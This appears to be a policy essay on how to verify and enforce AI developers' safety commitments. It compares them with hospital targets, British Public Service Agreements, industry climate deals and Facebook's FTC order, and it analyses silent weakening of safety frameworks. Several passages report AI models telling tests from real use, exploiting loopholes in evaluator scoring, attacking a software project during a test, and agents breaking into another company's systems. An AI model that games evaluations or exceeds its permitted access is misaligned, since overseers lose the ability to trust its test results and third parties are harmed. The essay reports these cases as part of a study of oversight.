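**Procedures** are the easiest to check. An agreement might require a committee to review each new model before release, and an inspector can read the company's minutes and emails. But a company could hold the meeting after its executives have already decided, or give the committee an hour to read 300 pages, and the records would look much the same as those of a serious review.

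**Tests** come closer to what matters. An outsider can confirm that a company ran a test, but the company usually decides which version of the model to test and how hard to try. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task at each attempt, one attempt will probably show nothing, while 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. An agreement that only requires a test for the ability lets the developer choose the number of attempts. Thresholds cause crowding here too, because if extra protections apply once a model scores 20%, a company whose model scores 21% has good reason to rerun the test.

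Safety tests have become less reliable, even when companies run them honestly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in how evaluators score them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies acted cautiously, but a company under a binding agreement might instead argue that an unclear result is not a breach.

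Later evidence points the same way. After one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with other models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reported that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. Some of the drop in attacks may come from models recognising the test, so a regulator couldn't safely credit all of it to better training. This problem doesn't arise when a regulator measures a hospital waiting list.

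A low number of **incidents** is a poor target. The developer holds the logs and decides what counts as serious, much as ambulance trusts decided which calls were life-threatening. A company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them, so penalising the total would punish it for looking. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant unit and suspended the work itself. A sensible agreement would protect a company that did the same, and penalise late or missing reports instead. Some incidents have outside victims, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and these victims can provide a partial check on the developer's reports.

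**Security controls**, such as limits on who can copy a model's files, also leave evidence that an inspector can examine. The company could apply them only to the systems named in the agreement, exempt senior staff, or tighten everything for the week of the inspection, as hospitals did by bringing in extra staff. But an authorised team of hackers can try to break in without warning. The result is better evidence than a checklist, although it reflects only one attempt by one team.

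The public cares about risk itself, but nobody has data on it. The worst accidents would be rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A company that ran a one in five chance of disaster every year would still be slightly more likely than not to get through three years without one. Measuring surgeons' performance poses a milder form of this problem. Bevan and Hood note that only about 2% of surgeons' patients die, so a single extra death can transform a surgeon's yearly record, and there is anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to take high-risk patients. A developer could estimate its risk with its own model, but it would have to choose the assumptions. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says that risk management for AI still has few quantitative benchmarks.

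Procedures and security controls are the substitutes an inspector can verify most easily, but they are also the least useful for predicting how a model will behave. A company could satisfy every clause about them and still release a dangerous model. Penalising bad test results would address the danger more directly, but it would also give the developer a stronger reason to avoid finding problems.

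### Whether imperfect indicators can still help

Bevan and Hamblin accept that gaming will happen. They argue that if a scheme gives nobody a reason to cheat, people probably aren't taking it seriously, and it won't change much. Officials should therefore plan for gaming from the beginning, which the English health department did not do.

They also argue that damage to reputation was the main force behind the English results, though the threat to chief executives' jobs may have contributed. They cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published a ranking of some hospitals, sent others their results privately, and gave the rest nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though they didn't lose patients and hadn't expected to. Damage to reputation is also the main penalty in most of the AI arrangements so far, but those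 have no official ranking that an ordinary reader could follow from year to year.

Random audits are the most practical defence. If a developer files 200 test reports a year and falsifies ten, an auditor who checks 20 at random against the raw logs has about a two in three chance of finding at least one. If the developer knows in advance which 20 the auditor will read, it can falsify only the others, and the chance falls to zero. Bevan and Hood compare random audits to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are working or what speed sets them off. The two also want inspectors to visit in person, partly because staff talk to them. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from an employee.

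Changing the indicators can also help, because a company has less time to learn how to game each one, but it can go wrong, as it did in the American job-training programme. Officials came to believe that their measures favoured quick placements over real training, so they began checking employment three months after trainees left and stopped judging agencies on cost. The later check seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings, but it also encouraged agencies to offer stopgaps such as transport allowances, which kept people in work until the check. Dropping the cost measure led agencies to offer more classroom courses, which were expensive and raised earnings least. Frequent changes also make progress hard to follow, as at Ghana's water company.

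AI targets may achieve less than hospital ones did. Propper and colleagues suggest that the English policy worked partly because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long, and because the government announced the tightening targets years ahead and provided more money. A frontier developer's staff may well want safe models, but their company is also competing with its rivals, and nobody can say years ahead which tests will still be useful. Patients could also report their waits in surveys, but a chatbot's users can't tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon.

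Courty and Marschke's work suggests a way to test whether gaming would ruin a safety target. If people are gaming an indicator, its link with the real goal should weaken once it is rewarded. They found some evidence of this when the job-training programme introduced its three-month measures. For AI, an outside team would need to test a random sample of models without warning, both before and after an agreement attached a penalty to the developer's own results, and record what the same models did in real use. If the developers' scores improved but the outside scores and the record of incidents did not, the target would be failing. If all three improved, and by more than at developers without a penalty, it would be reasonable to keep the target despite some gaming. No one can make this comparison until the earlier scores have been collected.

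## How commitments are rewritten after signing

An ambulance service that misses its target can alter its records, but getting the target changed is usually safer because nobody has to falsify anything. British government departments could seek new targets every two or three years, when they negotiated new agreements with the Treasury, but AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks at any time. By mid-2026, three-quarters of the changes developers had made to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and readers could not identify most of the changes from the companies' own explanations.

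### Britain's Public Service Agreements

The British government introduced Public Service Agreements in 1998. Each department promised the Treasury particular results in return for its budget, such as better literacy and numeracy in primary schools. Departments and the Treasury wrote new agreements at the spending reviews of 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2007, and a new government abandoned the system in 2010. In *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, credited the agreements with a clear focus on the government's main objectives.

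Officially, the targets did not change within a round. In March 2002 Ruth Kelly, a Treasury minister, told an MP that there had been no changes since the 2000 review, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The government rewrote the targets between rounds. That December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would set new dates for the targets it had missed. A minister replied by pointing to a new set of targets for 2003 to 2006, which the government would revisit in the next review (another entry in Hansard, 2002).

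Outsiders found the changes hard to follow. When an MP asked in 2004 how many agreements had amended targets, the Treasury gave no number but promised to publish details on its website of how the targets had "evolved" (Hansard, 2004). The Home Office's autumn 2006 report covered targets from three spending rounds, including two targets labelled PSA2, one from the 2002 round and one from the 2004 round (Home Office, 2006). The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Autumn Performance Report 2006* (2006) was more helpful because it had a section matching the department's 2002 targets to its 2004 ones.

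Politicians disagreed about how many of the 1998 targets departments had met. In January 2003 the Treasury put the figure at 87%, while the opposition said the government had failed or was failing on 40%. When another MP pressed the minister, Paul Boateng, he explained that the 87% were "met or partly met" (Hansard, 2003). One example was a target for 75% of 11-year-olds to reach the expected standard in numeracy; 73% did, up from 62%.

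The House of Commons committee on public administration then went through departmental reports to trace every 1998 target. Its chairman, Tony Wright, told MPs that either both sides were right or neither was, depending on how one counted targets that departments had "partly met" or "not yet met" (Hansard, 2004). According to a columnist in HSJ, a health service magazine, the government's figure also left out targets for which it had no data.

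Suppose departments had 100 targets, of which they met 50, partly met 20, missed 10 and had no data on 20. If the government leaves out the 20 without data, it can say that it met or partly met 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The opposition can say that the government failed to meet 30 of the 80, or 37.5%. Both figures are close to the real claims, but the departments have shown that they met only half of their targets.

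Vague targets also let ministers change a promise without editing it, by deciding what success meant after seeing the result. The National Audit Office found that for 36% of the indicators in the 2007 round, the basis for claiming success was unclear or open to dispute. Precise targets were riskier for ministers. Estelle Morris, the education secretary, had said she would resign if the government missed its literacy and numeracy targets, and did so after it narrowly missed them. Wright called this "an utter nonsense" and warned that it would tempt other ministers to set targets they were sure to meet.

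Few people were comparing one year's promises with the next. Talbot and Johnson (2007) found in *Performance anxiety* that seven parliamentary committees mentioned only 47 of 270 targets in their annual reports over three years. An official also told the researchers that the Treasury had agreed several departments' budgets for the 2007 round months before discussing their targets. A department that already has its money has less to lose from a weak target, and the Treasury has less to bargain with.

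In 2007 the government cut the number of agreements to 30, which a Treasury minister described as a drastic slimming down. A Labour MP pointed out that there were also 103 new departmental objectives, according to Public Finance's *Burnham defends new PSAs as a genuine reduction in targets* (2007). The auditors found these objectives much less well specified than the agreements, so a department could move a promise from the agreements to the objectives and still cover the same subject without committing to a measure.

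Some promises also outlasted the system meant to enforce them. One of the 2007 indicators committed the government to bringing the share of overweight and obese children back to its 2000 level by 2020, but by 2010 nobody was running the scheme. The next government set its own targets, and within two years it was also quietly dropping or changing them, according to the University of Manchester's *Targets what targets* (2012).

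A department needed the Treasury's consent to rewrite its agreement, but Treasury ministers also claimed the 87% figure in Parliament. Requiring the authority's consent gives little protection when the authority also wants the results to look good.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Some targets deserved to be dropped. Wright quoted the country's most senior civil servant on a target to increase the number of farmland birds, which a department could have met by breeding birds in cages and releasing them. The government wanted better care of the countryside, so replacing the target with a better measure of that would have corrected a mistake.

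Other cases are harder to judge from the new wording alone. The Northern Ireland Office had promised to make criminal justice fairer, more effective and more accessible, but its data covered only fairness, according to Public Finance's *Whitehall focus PSAs impeded by flawed data, says watchdog*. The department could have closed this gap by collecting the missing data or by deleting effectiveness and accessibility from the target, but deleting them would have abandoned part of the promise.

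A revision weakens a commitment if the organisation no longer has to do something the old wording required. The organisation then needs a reason that would still be good if it had been on course to keep the old promise. The weakening is quiet if the organisation doesn't tell readers which promise it loosened when it explains the revision.

The invented college promised to raise its graduates from 480 to 528 out of 800 returning students, or from 60% to 66%. In year three its managers point out that 40 of the 800 typically transfer and finish their degrees elsewhere, and they ask to exclude these students because the definition wrongly counts them as failures. This is a fair point whatever the college's results, but it raises the starting figure to 63.2% (480 out of 760) without any extra graduates. If the target stays at 66%, the college now needs 502 graduates, an increase of 22 instead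 of 48. To correct the definition and keep the promise, the ministry would have to raise the target to about 69.5%.

The reason given for easing targets should also be checked against the results. In April 2000 the Treasury minister Andrew Smith called the first round of agreements over-ambitious. A month later he told MPs that departments had met 90% of the targets with yearly deadlines, according to Public Finance's *Whitehall surprises by meeting ambitious PSAs* (2000). Targets with later deadlines may have been harder, but given these figures, over-ambition was a weak reason for easing the ones already due.

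Safety frameworks rarely contain a baseline figure that could be recalculated. A reader can still check whether the old text would have required the company to test, hold back or protect any model that the new text would not.

### Counting silent revisions

Earlier studies compared the texts of safety frameworks, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) was the first to measure how much of each revision the developer disclosed. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks of the 12 developers that have published one, along with whatever each company released to explain its changes. Seven of the 12 had revised their frameworks, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these revisions commitment by commitment, which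 produced 710 entries.

A commitment here is any statement in which the company takes on a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A plain description such as "we test models before release" counts as a strong commitment. Zhu looked for the counterpart of each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, then searched the new version for additions. A moved commitment now appears only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

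A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly the company is bound, what the company must disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording alone does not count. Dropping an item from a list that begins "including" is material because such a list sets the scope, but dropping one from a list that begins "for example" is not.

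Zhu then classified each change by what a person who read only the company's account would learn. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or the substance. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its list of changes includes "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't show that the discussions may become less frequent. A change is silent if the account gives no hint of it.

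There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The companies gave some account of the changes in eight of the 12 traced revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The unannounced share is 64% if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 30% if they do not.

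The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Zhu calculates no rate for them, so the measure doesn't penalize a company that explains nothing. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### Which way the promises moved

Across all 12 revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these changes, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. The share stayed between 67% and 78% when Zhu left out each company in turn, so no single developer produced the result.

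The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, the companies made about 249 changes that strengthened their commitments and 230 that weakened them. These totals don't cancel out, because a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for a lost commitment to pause. But the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole have shrunk, let alone by three-quarters.

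Companies disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, against 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu's significance test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 2%, but it treats every change as independent, and changes within one revision are not. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an account, although one of those contained only two strengthenings.

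Under the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But when they weakened a commitment, they more often mentioned the general area without saying what had changed. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe the new measures they have worked on.

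Longer explanations did little to reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its largest revision, but 67% of the changes were silent on the strict standard. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes. OpenAI listed 12 items and left 57% of its 42 changes silent, while Microsoft listed six and left 86% of its 21 silent. However, eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

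### One small revision, worked through

Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu left these out of the main count, reasoning that no edits would be hidden, then checked that assumption on one of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April.

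Zhu compared the two versions and identified 61 commitments. Anthropic had kept 56 unchanged, weakened four and added one. The redline marks all five of these material changes, so both rates are 0 out of 5.

Without the redline, a reader has only Anthropic's two summaries, which announce three of the five changes. They mention a fourth, to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not the direction of the change. They omit the fifth, which altered the comparison that decides whether a risk report must cover a model Anthropic uses only internally. The strict rate, which counts the fourth and fifth changes, is now 2 out of 5 (40%), and the lenient rate, which counts only the fifth, is 1 out of 5 (20%). With only five changes, each one moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

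Even with the redline, readers have to work out which edits matter, because six of the 15 it marks are editorial. Anthropic also never stated the direction of the fourth and fifth changes, and on a literal reading of the strict rule, they would still count against the company. Zhu concedes that a rate of zero for redlines is partly true by definition.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Three more runs of the same model then coded the entries separately, and Zhu went back to the 249 on which any run disagreed. Fresh copies of the model coded those 249 again without seeing the earlier answers.

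This work lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified changes from silent to partly announced. The claim that companies failed to spell out about two-thirds of their changes is therefore much safer than any claim about the share they hid completely.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

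Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules, settled the disputes and expected to find silent revisions. The other coders were all Claude models made by Anthropic, whose framework supplied two of the 12 revisions. Claude models checking one another would not reveal a bias they all share. A few people could test for this with little effort by coding the sample by hand, and Zhu has released the materials they would need.

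The rates also depend on what is counted. If Zhu counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Every commitment has the same weight, so a longer gap between reviews counts as much as a lost promise to stop training. Nobody has measured other industries this way, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusually high.

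### What the developers changed

The verbatim texts Zhu collected are less open to dispute than the rates, because anyone can compare them. The table summarises seven of the changes.

| Developer and date of new version | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | Nothing |
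| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep enabling outside research and government access for testing | Use outside evaluators at its discretion | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling as the example | Same threshold, with no figure | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve | It was adjusting the timing |
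| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training until required security is in place | Delay only while clearly ahead of competitors | A long explanation |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards cut the risk to moderate or lower | The change, in plain words |
| xAI, June 2026 | Keep the dishonesty rate on a named test below one in two | Apply general criteria, with no figure | Nothing |

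Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The 2024 version let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve interim measures instead of pausing, if these gave the same level of assurance. Until February 2026, Anthropic still promised that if a model needed stronger security, it would pause training comparable models until that security was in place.

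Version 3.0 replaced this with a conditional promise. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also need a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the promise does not require a delay if a rival is close behind. Anthropic also separated what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with provision for outside review.

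Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable in the current environment, and that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels of risk. By the test above, this is a retreat, because Anthropic changed the policy out of doubt that it could keep the old promise by itself. It was open about this main change, but in the same revision it also dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, without identifying either change. It has since withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so outsiders can't check what changed in it.

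In 2025, OpenAI made its main concession to competition by allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI included this in its list of 12 changes, but did not list a new footnote saying that smaller or modified versions of a model below the "High" threshold will not ordinarily need additional safety measures.

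Google DeepMind's 2025 revision likewise allowed it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The revision also changed the threshold for AI research. It dropped the example of a doubled pace, and it narrowed the definition from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development by the required amount to one that "has been used" to do so. A model with the ability would no longer meet the definition until somebody had used it that way.

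Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses in their frameworks that make their commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Each clause is defensible, since pausing alone may achieve little, but together they mean that one careless release by a fourth company could lead all three to loosen their commitments.

A company can report a weakening clearly, as Meta did when it listed a change in its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" (safeguards). The practical difference may be modest, because the old version also required staff to reduce the risk to moderate. Meta was less open in 2025, when it replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the best then available, but the replacement excluded models that would only match them.

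### The case for changing frameworks

Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea of if-then commitments in 2024, published a personal defence of Anthropic's new policy under the title *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought Anthropic could not change its commitments had misread the policy.

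Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had tested models with the abilities those frameworks covered. A company that learns it set a threshold in the wrong place should move it, and if the first drafts were too strict, most corrections will loosen them. Wright made a similar point about targets, quoting the head of the oil company BP, who said it could be very good to fail if you knew why and learned from it. Holding developers to every sentence they wrote in 2023 would also discourage them from writing anything specific in the next version.

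This is a good argument for revising a framework, but not for leaving changes out of the explanation. A company that has learned something can name the commitment it changed and say what it learned. California and the European Union already require some explanation when a framework changes, though not a list of every commitment affected. Such a list takes little work, since Anthropic has produced a full redline several times.

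The argument also fits some revisions better than others. A developer that changes a test because it no longer measures the danger is learning. Anthropic's conditional pause and OpenAI's clause about rivals are instead responses to the competitive pressure that Rosenbacke and colleagues want a joint contract to relieve.

If developers revised their commitments mainly because they had learned more, they would probably also tighten some as they discovered new dangers. Google DeepMind did so in April 2026, when it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. But it clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

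## Agreements with private firms under the threat of regulation

AI developers have been largely free to rewrite their safety frameworks, because no authority had to approve the changes and none had promised to act in response. European car makers accepted a stricter agreement in 1998. They promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to a quarter below the 1995 level by 2008, and the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, said it would seek binding limits if they failed. They missed the target, and the European Union adopted binding limits.

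The Commission's threat was a legal backstop, meaning a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if an agreement fails. Governments have also backed agreements with taxes and enforceable orders. The firms that made these agreements were private and did not depend on public grants, so they resemble AI developers more than universities or state enterprises do.

### The car makers' promise

In 1995 the average new car sold in the EU emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Member states wanted 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In April 1997 the European Parliament objected to an agreement with the industry and called for legal limits, but the Commission still negotiated one. In July 1998 ACEA, the European manufacturers' association, committed to an average of 140 grams by 2008, with the support of 11 companies including BMW, Renault and Volkswagen. Japanese and Korean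 manufacturers promised the same for 2009, according to a text of the later law (Council of the EU, 2008).

The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) reproduces the commitment, including what the companies wanted in return. ACEA assumed that as long as it kept its promises, there would be no new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide, and no extra taxes for the same purpose. Refusing to sign would have been risky, because a month earlier the Commission had told Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks broke down.

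The target applied to ACEA's members as a group, and the Commission would not include any company's own results in its official reports, to avoid distorting competition. If a company with 5% of the group's sales had left its cars at 186 grams while everyone else reached 140, the group's average would have been 142.3 grams. The company would have saved the whole cost of developing cleaner engines, all the members would have shared the risk of regulation, and the Commission would not have named the company in its official reports.

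ACEA also left most of the work until late. It estimated a range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 but stated that this was not a commitment of any sort. Reaching that range meant cutting 2 to 2.6 grams a year from 1995, while getting from there to 140 by 2008 meant cutting 5 to 6 grams a year. A company could therefore appear on course in 2003 with the faster cuts still to come.

In its formal reply, *The reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress by 2003. It made an exception for failures that were not the industry's fault. ACEA had already listed possible causes, such as poor fuel and weaker efforts by foreign competitors, and either could have become an excuse.

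In 2008 the average new car in the EU emitted 153.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), which summarises the Commission's monitoring report. Emissions had fallen by 32.5 grams, about 70% of the promised 46. The Commission had previously taken 0.7% off such figures to allow for a change in the test, but that would still leave the 2008 average at about 152 grams. The figure covers every manufacturer, so the average for ACEA's members may have been slightly different.

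Nobody knows how much of that fall the agreement caused. ACEA was relying on direct-injection engines, which it hoped to put in up to 90% of new cars, and competition would have led carmakers to adopt some of them anyway. Japanese and Korean manufacturers had signed similar commitments, so there was no obvious comparison group.

The Commission carried out its threat. The Council had the text of a binding regulation by December 2008, and the EU adopted it the following year. The regulation set a target for each manufacturer and a charge for exceeding it, so manufacturers could no longer rely on the group average.

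But Parliament had demanded this kind of law in 1997. The companies delayed it for more than a decade by signing the agreement, and the only consequence of missing the target was the regulation they would otherwise have faced sooner. Such a threat gives a firm little reason to keep its promise unless the later law will be harsher than the one it avoided. An AI developer that expects regulation eventually could likewise gain from signing an agreement and then breaking it.

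### A tax discount for negotiated targets

Britain backed its agreements with a tax already in law. From April 2001 the Climate Change Levy added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount on the levy by signing a Climate Change Agreement, a promise to meet a target for energy use or carbon emissions.

A factory that spends £1 million a year on energy before tax would owe about £150,000 under the levy, but only £30,000 with an agreement. If it misses its target, it risks losing this discount of £120,000 a year. Unlike the car makers, it knows in advance how much it could lose.

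*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) explains that the agreements still had soft targets. The targets, which the government negotiated with trade associations and individual plants, required energy efficiency to improve by 11% on average between 2000 and 2010. The government expected a 4.8% improvement without the targets, but other forecasts were 9.5%, or 11.5% after allowing for the levy. By 2002 the participating industries reported saving 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, almost twice what they had promised for 2010.

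Each industry could choose the baseline year for measuring its progress. More than two-thirds chose a year before 2000, some as early as 1990, so they got credit for savings they had made before the scheme existed. Plants that missed their targets could keep the discount if their industry as a whole met its targets, and about 250 plants or groups of plants did so in 2004. Others could buy cheap emission allowances. The share meeting their targets was 88% in the first period, 98% in the second and 99% in the third.

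Martin and colleagues compared plants that paid the full levy with plants that had agreements. In a simple comparison, fully taxed plants cut electricity use by only about 3% more than plants with agreements, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This comparison is misleading because plants chose whether to sign, and the heaviest energy users gained most from the discount.

Eligibility provided a better test because only plants whose activities fell under an older set of pollution rules could sign, and those rules had little to do with energy. For example, plants that made glass containers qualified but plants that recycled them did not, although both processes use a great deal of energy. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the levy. Using eligibility to correct for plants choosing whether to sign, Martin and colleagues estimated that paying the full tax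 reduced electricity use by 22.6% more than having an agreement did. They found no detectable effect on jobs, output or plant closures, though their test could have missed a small increase in closures.

The estimate applies to the first few years and to plants that would have taken the discount if they could. It compares an agreement with a tax rather than with no policy. Ekins and Etheridge had concluded that the package saved more carbon than a tax without discounts would have, because negotiating targets made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. Martin and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on the government's pessimistic forecast of what firms would have done on their own.

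The discount cost the government an estimated £366 million in 2003. By the study's rough calculation, charging everyone the full levy would have cut manufacturers' electricity use by at least 13.4%. Ministers had offered the discount to protect British firms from foreign competition, but the study found little sign of the harm they feared. Foreign competition is also the usual argument for regulating AI developers lightly.

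Ball's plan for private AI regulators has a similar structure, since a developer would escape some lawsuits by meeting an agreed standard. If that standard is as easy to meet as the British targets, developers might take less care than they would if they faced the lawsuits.

### An industry code without penalties

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created Responsible Care, a code of self-regulation that every member had to adopt. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the code as a response to the public's negative view of the industry. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

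The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but each one decided how much and how. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but never had.

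Safety frameworks share much of this design, since the developer chooses its own thresholds and usually judges whether it has met them. But chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

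Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the code began, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left. They are therefore more confident that the code did not improve members' performance than that it made it worse. Weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a company could have reported a large reduction and credited the code.

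Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. After correcting for which companies chose to join, they estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-members' plants.

By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

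A possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms people outside the company. A code that spreads good practice can help a company do what already serves its interests. If this explanation is right, a voluntary AI code may be better at preventing embarrassing failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, than at preventing harms that are hard to trace to one developer.

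In 2005 the association began to require outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents. Checking that a company has the right procedures may not change much if those procedures never specify a result. The outside auditors in the 2026 White House accord could have the same problem.

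### Facebook's 2012 order

A company that signs an order with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accepts duties backed by penalties. Facebook signed one to settle FTC accusations that it had misled users about privacy. The order became final in August 2012 and barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information or how well users could control it. Facebook also had to run a reasonable privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years.

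The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook broke the order almost immediately. At the time, an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. Facebook had put a notice about this on its main privacy page in May 2012, but removed the notice four months after the order became final. Apps could still collect data about friends who chose the strictest sharing settings on that page, unless those friends also changed their settings on a separate page for apps. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop the practice, but according to the FTC, some apps continued to receive friends' data until at least June 2018.

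Facebook chose its own assessor, the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported. PwC concluded in all three reviews that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The last review covered 2015 to 2017, which overlapped with the collection of data on an estimated 87 million Facebook users by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, between 2014 and 2016. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 review through a freedom of information request.

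The FTC also had an early warning. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC's first review, delivered in 2013, included a caveat about the device makers that Facebook had given access to data. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

Facebook settled again in July 2019, this time for $5 billion. The FTC said this was almost 20 times larger than any previous privacy or data security penalty worldwide. It was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, for conduct that lasted more than five years.

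The new order runs for 20 years and tries to repair the monitoring:

- The assessor must gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove it.
- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and only that committee can remove the company's compliance officers.
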